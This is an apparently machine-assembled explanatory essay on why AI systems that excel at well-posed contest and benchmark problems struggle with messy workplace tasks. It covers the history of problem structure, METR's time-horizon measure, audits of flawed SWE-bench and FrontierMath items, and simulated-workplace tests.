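# Well-Posed Contest Problems and Messy Real Work: What the Difference Does to AI Performance

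## What makes a problem well-posed and a work task messy

A problem is well-posed if its statement contains everything needed to solve it and a fixed test can judge whether an answer is right. Olympiad mathematics, programming contests and multiple-choice science exams consist of such problems, but most paid work does not. An engineer or an accountant usually starts from an incomplete request and has to find out what the person asking wants, which facts bear on it, and when the job is good enough. Psychologists and computer scientists have written about this contrast since the 1950s. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers test AI systems mostly on well-posed problems, while employers and governments want to know how the same systems will do at work.

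Success at well-posed problems does not guarantee success at messy tasks. David Rein, a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do, discussed this in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, recorded in September 2025. He said that models could answer International Mathematical Olympiad questions that very few people can solve, yet often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the example may be out of date. It also combines several differences between an olympiad question and an errand, and an AI system could handle some of them well and others badly.

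### Two meanings of "well-posed"

The term "well-posed" comes from mathematics, where its strict sense goes back to Jacques Hadamard's 1902 work on the partial differential equations of physics. Under the definition now named after him, a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, if there is only one, and if it varies continuously with the data, so that a small measurement error produces only a small error in the answer. Predicting how heat will spread through a metal bar is well-posed, but working out the bar's temperatures an hour ago from its present ones is not, because tiny measurement errors grow enormously when one runs the equation backwards. Wikipedia's *Well-posed problem* describes the usual remedy, regularisation, in which the mathematician adds assumptions, such as that the solution is smooth, so that a computer can handle the problem. People also add assumptions to a vague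 request at work, but the person who made the request may not share them.

The looser sense that suits contests and AI tests drops two of Hadamard's conditions, uniqueness and continuity. A programming contest may accept any of a thousand valid outputs, and changing one digit in a number theory question can change the answer completely. The looser sense instead requires a test that separates right answers from wrong ones. It also requires a complete statement, though "everything needed" excludes general knowledge of the field, such as theorems contestants are expected to know.

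### Problems defined by a test

The emphasis on a test is as old as AI research. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the 1955 funding request that gave the field its name, calls a problem well-defined if one can check mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. John McCarthy, who co-wrote the proposal, gave the same definition in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956). He required the test to confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but allowed it either to report failure or to run forever on a wrong one.

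Since any such test is a computation, McCarthy could express every well-defined problem as finding an input n for which f(n) = r, where f is a function computed by a Turing machine (an idealised computer) and r is a target value. In a search for a proof, for example, f(n) equals 1 when the number n encodes a valid proof of the theorem and 0 otherwise, and r is 1. A machine can solve any solvable problem by trying one number after another, provided it runs each computation for a limited number of steps at a time so that it doesn't get stuck on one that never ends. If no solution exists, the search never ends. McCarthy compared the method to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays in order.

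Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) started from the same definition and showed that a problem with a fixed test can still be hard. Blind search will eventually find any solution that exists, so in one sense all well-defined problems are trivial, but in practice the search takes far too long. Minsky estimated that a full search of checkers involves about 10⁴⁰ move choices and a full search of chess about 10¹²⁰, and that even a computer built from every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search chess.

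McCarthy also noted that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined. In some, answers can be more or less satisfactory, but nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. Minsky considered a comparator, a device that picks the better of any two attempts. A comparator does not make a problem well-defined, because it sets no goal, but if its choices are consistent with one another, a machine can use it to make progress until time runs out. Much office work is roughly like this. A manager can often tell which of two drafts she prefers long before she can list what a finished draft must contain.

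In *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982), McCarthy recalled that methods of this kind work backwards from the test and use neither common sense nor facts about the subject. The idea had not seemed promising to him even when he wrote the original paper in the summer of 1952, and he spent most of his time on methods that involve knowledge.

### Ill-structured problems

In an ill-structured problem, the solver must partly work out the goal, the relevant information or the test of success. Walter Reitman gave the first extensive account of such problems in 1964, and in a book the following year he analysed what a composer said aloud while writing a fugue. The composer began with hardly any constraints and came up with the rest while writing. The main constraint at the start was that the result be a fugue, which Reitman called an open constraint because it leaves so much unspecified.

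Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, took up Reitman's example and asked whether ill-structured problems are beyond AI methods. He first collected the conditions that people had proposed for a well-structured problem. Such a problem has a definite criterion for testing a solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal, every state in between, the moves between states, and any knowledge it might acquire. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation captures the laws of that world with complete accuracy. All of this takes only a feasible amount of computation and search.

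Hardly any problem meets the criteria for being well-structured. A mechanical checker can verify a proof in formal logic, but a good prover may borrow an analogy from another proof or step outside the formal language, and nobody can list such resources in advance. Chess has a definite best move in principle, but no player can compute it, so players rely on approximate evaluations and revise them when an opponent does something unexpected. Simon called chess well-structured in the small and ill-structured in the large. He found no sharp boundary between the two kinds of problem and claimed, with what he said was only slight exaggeration, that all problems start out ill-structured and gain structure as someone prepares them for a solver.

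Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client has given a rough idea of the family's size and a budget, which the architect mentally multiplies by 1.5 or 2. Thinking about the house reminds the architect of things to settle, such as the site and the number of storeys. Thinking about the heating raises more specific requirements, such as the indoor temperature to maintain and the coldest weather to expect. At any given moment the architect is working on a fairly well-structured piece, and the pieces change as memory, drawings and models supply new requirements. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments contributed, each with a reasonably clear task, and they met to work out compromises when their requirements conflicted.

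Some critics of early AI programs argued that the real thinking happens while someone gives a problem its structure, and that the program does only what is left. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell replied that, if this were so, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem for a person, because the later ones would need no new structure. But Simon conceded that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem, and only a fraction into solving it once it is structured. This matters for AI tests because their designers do most of the structuring before any AI system receives the task.

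Simon expected that the methods machines already used would extend to ill-structured problems, without anything fundamentally new, if they were combined with a very large memory and a way of recalling the right part of it at the right time. This claim is about the kind of process the work requires, and the paper contains no measurements that would show how often a particular system will succeed.

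Psychologists have drawn a related contrast between academic and practical intelligence. Ulric Neisser (1976) made the distinction, and Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg (1985) developed it through research on tacit knowledge, the know-how that a job requires but nobody openly teaches. Academic problems are formulated by other people, come with all the necessary information and have a single right answer, while practical problems often require the solver to notice the problem, find the information and choose among several acceptable answers. Wagner and Sternberg found that tacit knowledge correlated with career success among managers and academic psychologists but had little relation to their measure of verbal reasoning. AI systems may not show the same split as people, but the finding makes it unsafe to infer skill at practical problems from scores on academic ones.

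### An olympiad question and a sales report

An invented pair of tasks illustrates the contrast. The contest problem is to find the largest positive integer n such that n + 7 divides n³ + 50. Dividing n³ + 50 by n + 7 leaves a remainder of −293, so n + 7 must divide 293. Since 293 is prime, the largest possible n is 286. A program can mark an answer by comparing it with that number.

The work request is a message to an analyst: "The regional figures in the third-quarter sales report look wrong. Can you fix them before the two o'clock meeting?" To do this well, she has to do five things that the contest question didn't require.

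1. Find the context. Three files have "Q3 sales" in their names, and only the regional teams remember that two territories merged in August.
2. Settle the requirements. "Wrong" could mean that the regions do not add up to the national total, or that someone counted returned goods as sales. The sender may want corrected figures, or only an explanation to give at the meeting.
3. Meet standards that nobody wrote down. The finance director expects figures in thousands, the same layout as last quarter, and a note wherever a published number has changed.
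4. Check the result without a ready test. The analyst can compare her totals with the invoices, but matching totals do not prove that each sale sits in the right region.
5. Deal with people. The colleague who entered the data is travelling, and the head of the northern region will want to hear before two o'clock that his number has fallen.

The arithmetic is far easier than the number theory, but the request is hard to carry out because it is messy, meaning that it has features of real tasks that well-posed problems leave out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that Rein was discussing, similarly describes work that is under-specified or poorly scoped, that has unclear feedback or success criteria, or that requires someone to coordinate several streams of activity in real time. The paper turns this idea into a list of sixteen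 factors.

They also define context as information that experienced employees use, that the task description omits, and that most outside experts do not have. A developer who maintains a piece of software uses past bugs to guess at the cause of a new one, and the organisation's priorities to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. Messiness therefore depends partly on who does the work. The colleague who built last year's sales report knows which file is the right one, but a new employee does not, and neither does an AI system that cannot read the team's messages. Simon made the same point about structure in general, which he considered a relation between a problem and the powers of its solver.

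### Measuring AI systems on tasks

Most published figures on AI performance come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most use an automatic grader, a program that scores answers without human judgement, for instance by running tests on code. On longer tasks, the system being tested is an agent, an AI model that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal. It might open files, run a program, read the error message and try again.

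Benchmark designers have an incentive to choose well-posed tasks because such tasks are more convenient. In the AXRP interview, Rein said METR focuses on software because it worries most about risks that depend on software and AI research skills, because AI developers concentrate on the same fields, and because work in those fields is much easier to check automatically than, say, a short story.

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals, called baseliners, to do most of the longer ones, had their own staff time the shortest, and estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, a kind of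 average that stops one very slow attempt from dominating. They then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human time and h is the system's horizon. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the fit estimates h and β separately for each system. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the system's probability of success is σ(0) = 1/2.

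Suppose a system has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.86. On a task that takes a person 24 minutes, log h − log t is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.61. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.38, so the predicted chance of success, σ(1.38), is about 0.80. On an eight-hour task, the same steps give about 0.23. The slope is invented but realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a system completes 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, and here it is five times shorter.

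Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The introduction to the AXRP episode gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. These figures don't mean that a system can do half of all the work that takes an employee that long. The formula has no term for messiness, so it predicts the same chance of success for two tasks of equal length, however much they differ in other ways. Every task behind the estimates also had an automatic grader, so the estimates leave out much of what the analyst faced with her sales report.

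### Messiness, difficulty and length

A task's difficulty is separate from its length. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation might each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to set expertise aside, so it times people who already have the skills and hopes to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

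A hard problem can be entirely clean. In one of METR's tasks, as Rein described it, the solver gets a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that condenses any file into a short code, and must find two different inputs that produce the same code. This takes expertise, because the solver has to know the published attacks on MD5 and adapt them. But checking the answer takes only a moment, since it just means running both inputs through the algorithm and comparing the results. Long tasks can also be clean. A software project can occupy people for months and still be easy to check throughout.

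A short task can be messy. Kwa and colleagues tried three AI models on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The simplest issue for the developers who maintain the repository was to write plain comments across ten files, which took them less than five minutes. The models failed at it in about 30 attempts. That is surprising given how little time the maintainers needed. OpenAI's o1, one of the three models, had a horizon of about 39 minutes, and the formula, with the slope from the example above, would give it an 85% chance of success on a five-minute task.

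But a baseliner who did not know the code needed 93 minutes for the same issue, and the formula predicts that o1 would succeed on only 32% of tasks that long. So a task's measured length can include part of what makes it messy, if the person being timed also lacks the context. The evidence is thin, covering one issue and models from 2024, but the problem is general. A "five-minute task" may take five minutes only for someone who has worked on the project for a year.

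Longer tasks also tend to be messier. This is generally true of METR's own tasks, and Kwa and colleagues had very few short tasks with a high messiness score. So when an AI system fails at a long, messy task, researchers have to compare that task with others of similar length before attributing the failure to messiness.

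## How contest problems and benchmark tasks are made well-posed

Contest organisers and benchmark designers must work hard to make a problem well-posed. They succeed fairly well with problems that mathematicians and programmers invent for the purpose, but researchers who tried to make real software work well-posed have had much more trouble.

### Olympiads and programming contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two days. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each participating country except the host may propose up to six problems, each with a solution, and no proposal may have appeared in another competition. A committee in the host country picks a shortlist. According to the Art of Problem Solving wiki page *International Mathematical Olympiad*, there can easily be more than 100 proposals, and the shortlist has 26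 to 32. The jury, made up mainly of the national team leaders, then chooses the six problems, and a leader who already knows a shortlisted problem has to tell the others.

The jury also settles the wording. It prepares official versions in five languages and approves a translation into every other language the contestants need, so mathematicians from many countries read each statement closely before any student does. Some ambiguity can remain, so contestants may send in written questions during the first half hour of each day's exam, and the jury decides how to reply.

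IMO contestants write proofs, so the "fixed test" is a marking scheme applied by experts. The jury approves a scheme for each problem before the contest. Afterwards, the contestant's team leaders and a separate group of coordinators independently mark each solution out of seven points, then meet to agree on a score.

Programming contests use an automatic grader, which runs each contestant's program on hidden inputs and stops it if it takes too long. The judges have to set limits on the input, write a reference solution and prepare test data. Suppose a task gives a list of n numbers and asks whether any two of them add up to a given total. If n is at most 1,000, a program can try all of the roughly 500,000 pairs in well under a second. If n can reach 200,000, there are about 20 billion pairs, and the contestant needs a faster method, such as sorting the list first. Contestants can therefore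 work out from the input limit how efficient their program must be. A developer at work often has to find out for herself how much data a program will handle.

The reference solution is the judges' own program, which shows that the task can be solved within the limits and gives them outputs to check submissions against. Łacki's *ISC procedures and policies* describes how the scientific committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming counterpart of the IMO, chooses its tasks. The committee usually rejects a proposal at the first stage if it doesn't describe the intended solution. It grades the remaining 20 to 30 proposals for difficulty, novelty and accessibility, then selects six for the contest and typically three as reserves.

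Under the committee's policy, if a test input breaks the rules in the task statement, the judges correct it and mark every submission again. If the test data are valid but too weak to catch an incorrect program, the program normally keeps its points, unless the data differ from what the judges intended before the contest.

### Benchmark questions with one checkable answer

Benchmark designers have borrowed much of this process. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. They required each question to be precise, unambiguous, solvable and hard to look up, with a short answer that experts in the field would accept. They banned open-ended questions and ones that depend on subjective interpretation. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need an exact answer, which an AI model compares with the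 stored one.

Contributors could submit a question only if leading AI models failed it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple choice. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which human reviewers then checked in two rounds. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this filter partly explains the low initial scores. They also warn that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not, on its own, suggest that a system can do research autonomously.

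FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, has similar rules. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one would take a specialist several hours, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. An AI system answers with a short Python function that returns a definite object, often an integer or a symbolic expression, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

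These rules limit what a question can be about. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) gathered 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. Each answer had to be unique and nearly impossible to guess, and could not be a proof. Some questions turned out to have so few possible answers that guessing was easy. Many contributors would have preferred to ask about their current research, but the organisers ruled out questions that rely on unpublished work.

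A related Epoch project collects unsolved problems whose solutions a program can verify. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that this requirement favors problems that ask for a concrete object or an algorithm, and excludes many important mathematical questions. It adds that AI may be especially good at the kind of problem that remains. So even in mathematics, an automatically graded benchmark covers only part of what researchers do.

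*OpenFrontiers* (2026) goes furthest in removing human judgement from grading. A solution must be a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, and two independent checkers must accept it. But these checks don't establish whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant, so if the checkers accept a proof of the opposite of the expected answer, the organisers freeze the item until someone has reviewed the statement.

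### Errors in the mathematics benchmarks, and current scores

Many mistakes remain in benchmark problems even after careful rules and expert review. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that its AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, or 42% of the original set in total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Models had apparently been losing points for correct answers.

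Stump and colleagues had a similar experience on a smaller scale. After an AI review flagged 16 possible problems in their questions, the contributors revised 12 statements and the organisers removed three questions. The contributors later corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the ones OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

AI systems now do very well on well-posed mathematics. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of their systems had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, with 88%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post.

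On the Leipzig questions, the best score from a single run rose from 44 out of 100 in May 2026 to 91 in September. Part of that rise may come from web search and code execution, which Stump and colleagues allowed only in the later run.

These scores come mostly from questions with short answers. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argued that contests with integer answers usually reward different skills from proof contests or the work of a mathematician. But newer systems have also done well when experts judge full solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes a test called First Proof in which four systems attempted ten research problems with unpublished solutions. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that the referees considered essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. This does not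 mean that any one system solved all seven. Nine of the survey's authors are also listed as developers or lead investigators of one of the four systems.

### Turning software work into test questions

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from issues (bug reports or feature requests) that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each issue is paired with the pull request that resolved it, a proposed code change that the project accepted. The AI agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue.

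An automatic grader then runs two groups of tests, which the agent never sees. Tests in the first group failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so passing them is supposed to mean that the agent has resolved the issue. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, and they check that the agent has not broken anything else.

This arrangement can go badly wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether he was missing something. An agent would first have to decide whether this was a bug or intended behaviour. The developers chose to keep ignoring the setting and to warn users that they would remove it in a later version. The hidden test checks for the exact wording of that warning, which the developers worked out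 in a discussion the agent cannot read. An agent that made the setting work would therefore fail the test, even though it had resolved the user's complaint.

To find out how common such cases were, OpenAI hired 93 developers who knew Python to examine a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified statements and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including tasks with other major flaws, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

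With the best publicly available agent software, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the filtered tasks, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Part of this rise could come from an easier mix of tasks, since OpenAI found that fewer than 10% of the filtered tasks would take a developer more than an hour, compared with about 22% of the original ones. But the mix of lengths cannot explain the whole rise, because scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, most clearly among the shorter ones, where there were enough tasks to compare.

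The filter removed a much larger share of the long tasks. About 377 of the 1,699 tasks fell into the hour-plus range, and only 45 of them (about 12%) ended up in SWE-bench Verified, even though OpenAI included as many long tasks as it could. Roughly 37% of the shorter tasks passed the filter. Longer fixes probably come with more tests, so there are more chances for one of them to depend on a detail the issue never mentions. The filtered set is therefore of little use for measuring performance on work that takes a developer half a day.

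Some of the discarded tasks could still be solved. If GPT-4o solved 16% of all the tasks and 33.2% of the roughly 32% that the filter kept, it must have solved about 8% of those the filter removed. This estimate is rough, and the model may have seen some of the fixes in its training data, but it fits with OpenAI's own view that the filter was probably overzealous.

### Flaws that survived the filter

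In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems it had helped to clean. The audit, described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), focused on the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these problems, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems.

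That share does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. But the 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full set, well above the 5 to 10% error rate that Epoch had previously estimated, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The true number could be higher, since the audit skipped problems that o3 solved reliably. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

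Most of the faults were in the tests. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required some detail of the developers' solution. In one case they imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue didn't mention, so they would crash on a fix that did the same job under another name. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the problem description left out. One pull request had fixed three separate bugs in a mathematical function, but the benchmark's description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

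Some models passed such tests anyway. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that this setting might have been introduced around version 4.1 of the software, apparently because its training data included the project's release notes. A developer on the project would have known about the setting from the discussions around it. The model filled in the missing information by recalling what the project eventually did, which it could not do for an issue that nobody has resolved yet.

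OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

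OpenAI has an interest in these results, because tests that reject correct solutions make its own models look worse. But anyone can inspect the public examples, and some of the errors it reported favour the models. The engineers' most common complaint, which applied to 9.4% of the whole set, was that the tests checked too little and could let an incomplete fix pass.

OpenAI traces the trouble to where the tasks come from. Developers write issues and pull requests for one another, often during a long exchange. Someone who reports a bug can leave out details because the maintainers know the software and can ask for the rest. Someone who has already seen the solution usually writes the tests in a pull request, to check that this particular change works rather than to accept every other good solution. A benchmark includes the opening message and the final tests but omits the conversation in which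 people agreed on what to do.

### What cleaning removes

One can view cleaning a benchmark as removing measurement noise, or as removing part of the work the benchmark was supposed to measure.

There is a strong case for treating a test item as noise when passing it depends on something that no amount of skill could recover. Nobody could deduce the exact words of the scikit-learn warning from the issue. Similarly, a FrontierMath problem with a wrong answer key doesn't measure mathematical ability. Removing or correcting such items makes scores more accurate and, in these cases, higher.

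The code change for the `copy` setting was small, and a good part of the work was deciding between a repair and a warning and agreeing on what to tell users. When annotators discard such an issue because its statement is unclear, the benchmark loses a task in which resolving the ambiguity was part of the job. The heavy losses among longer tasks suggest that this happens most often where the work is most substantial.

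GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the filtered tasks and 16% on the original SWE-bench, which included the discarded ones, but the lower score is no better an estimate of its success at real project work. The original benchmark gave the agent nobody to ask and accepted only the resolution that the developers had happened to choose, so an agent that sensibly asked what the user wanted would have received no credit for it. The 16% therefore reflects both coding mistakes and failures to guess the developers' choices.

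An agent can resolve some ambiguities by reading the surrounding code. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI counted these as a fair part of the task and tried to separate them from missing information. The 2024 annotators had time to get to know each project but were not necessarily experts in it, and a single objection was enough to remove a task. They probably discarded some tasks that the benchmark could have measured and that a developer familiar with the code would have found clear enough.

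A score on SWE-bench Verified is best understood as a measure of how well a system makes short, clearly described changes to existing code, though faulty tests and remembered solutions can distort it. It does not show that maintainers would accept the changes. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmark tasks from scratch. That should make the task descriptions clearer and the tests fairer, but the developers will also do more of the structuring, which Simon observed takes up much of the effort in solving a problem.

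## Finding the context a task depends on

When benchmark designers clean up a task, they often add facts that a worker would otherwise have to find. Finding them takes several skills. The analyst with the sales report first has to notice that something is missing, which is hard because the person who asked for her help didn't mention it. She then has to think of where it might be, perhaps in an old email thread or a colleague's memory. She has to search for the right words, because a search for "merger" will miss an email about "the new northern area". Her sources may conflict, so she has to work out which of the three "Q3 sales" files is current. She also has to decide when to stop, since nobody will tell her when she has found everything that matters.

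AI models released in 2024 often failed to look for information they needed. Kwa and colleagues found several examples in transcripts of METR's tests. In one task, the instructions pointed the agent to a file documenting an API, an interface through which programs send requests to one another. Even agents that completed the task usually guessed which requests the API would accept and read the documentation only after a guess caused an error. In a security puzzle, agents had to open a file without knowing how its text was encoded. They tried one encoding after another, and no agent ran the standard command that would have identified the right one.

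Agents also stopped too early. Kwa and colleagues classified 16 of 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 as abandoning the task prematurely, compared with 8 of 31 for an older GPT-4 model, although o1's failures came from harder tasks. This kind of failure often meant submitting an answer before looking at all the relevant code or information.

A wrong guess about an API at least produces an error message, but if the analyst guesses wrong about which sales file is current, she will probably write a tidy report with the wrong numbers.

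### METR's pull-request experiment

Kwa and colleagues tested AI systems on work that depends on context, using five recent issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. METR's staff had needed to resolve these issues anyway, and the models could not have seen the fixes in their training data. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so the researchers split it, making six tasks. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on each task, usually five times per model, and hired outside contractors to attempt some of the same tasks.

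The repository's maintainers scored the results by hand, as if they were reviewing pull requests. An attempt got 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could merge it, 0.75 if they could merge it despite small blemishes, and 1 if they could merge it as it was. Contractors also reviewed attempts, but their scores were much less consistent. The correlations were 50 to 60% for contractors and 88 to 91% for maintainers, which suggests that even judging the work required context.

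| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | GPT-4o average score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet average score | o1 average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1.0) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min (1.0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
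| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The smallest gap, on Issue 8, is probably an underestimate, because the contractor's work still needed changes after nearly two hours. Issue 8 had a short title and one sentence, which said that the project's bootstrapping (estimating uncertainty by resampling the data many times) did not reweight runs. A maintainer would know which weights the analysis used and where the resampling happened in the code, but a contractor had to find out. Issue 1 included an error message that identified the failing step and the missing file, and all three models had some success with it.

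Issue 11, the request for plain comments described earlier, had the widest gap. The maintainers were presumably so fast because they already knew what each file was for. The contractor eventually produced work they could merge despite small blemishes. None of the models' 31 attempts (12 by GPT-4o, 11 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8 by o1) fully succeeded. GPT-4o averaged 0.02, which is consistent with one score of 0.25 and eleven zeros.

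Kwa and colleagues concluded that the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did. The horizon formula allows a rough check on the four tasks that both groups attempted. With the slope of 0.86 used earlier and o1's horizon of 39 minutes, it predicts an average success rate of about 80% from the maintainers' times and about 33% from the contractors' times. o1's average score on those tasks was 0.43, which is closer to the prediction from the contractors' times, though scores with partial credit are not quite the same as success rates.

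This makes sense because METR measures the horizon by how long baseliners take, and they lack a project's context just as an agent does. But the contractors and the models seemed to struggle for different reasons. Some contractors did not know the project's tools and techniques, such as DVC, which tracks versions of data files. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code base. So the time a contractor takes on a task might predict whether a model succeeds without explaining why.

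The sample is too small to settle the question. Neither set of times predicts which of the four tasks o1 could do. It did well on two and scored zero on the other two, though the contractors had needed more than an hour for each. Even if the predictions based on maintainers' times were correct, o1 would fail two or more of four such tasks about one time in six by chance. Each contractor time comes from a single attempt, and all the issues come from one repository.

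The gap between the two groups of people is better supported, since it was large on all four tasks. If it held for other software work, the 110-minute horizon that METR estimated for o3 would correspond to about 6 to 22 minutes of a maintainer's time. That figure is probably too low for most of METR's own tasks, which the designers chose partly because they need little context, but it may be more realistic for work in the middle of a long project.

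Checking the work takes time too. Maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to score each submission, though less for easy issues. If an issue takes a maintainer five minutes to fix, delegating it to an agent saves little time even when the agent fixes it correctly.

### Tests set in simulated workplaces

By 2026, test designers had started to build simulated workplaces in which agents must find the facts they need. AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has 91 tasks across four projects, each several weeks long. The agents have to produce work such as financial models and board presentations. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts the source material at nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the sources contradict each other.

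When the test launched in June 2026, the top-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every rubric criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

Artificial Analysis also worked out the smallest set of files that a model must read to pass each rubric item. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the items that required no files beyond the prompt, and about 40% of those that required five or more. The difference of 15 percentage points is a reasonable first estimate of how much scattered information lowers these models' pass rate, although items that draw on many files may also involve harder analysis. But the models also failed about 45% of the items for which the prompt contained all the information they needed, so a failure to find files cannot explain most of their lost marks.

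Weaker models often missed relevant files, or submitted unusable work or none at all. Stronger models more often met some requirements but overlooked others, including ones stated in the task itself. Faulty or unfinished analysis was common at every level of ability.

Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the leaderboard for an updated version of the benchmark, ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1813, compared with 1669 for Fable 5.1. These ratings rank models against one another and combine the rubric results with judgements of analysis and presentation, so we can't tell from them how far the 3% has risen.

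APEX-Agents (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. To build it, teams of professionals spent 5 to 10 days on each of 33 projects. They took roles such as partner or analyst, emailed one another, and produced spreadsheets and slide decks, while one of them played the customer. Each resulting "world" contains 166 files on average, and the professionals wrote 480 tasks that require an agent to use those files. Experts attempted a fifth of the tasks and took an average of 1.37 hours per task.

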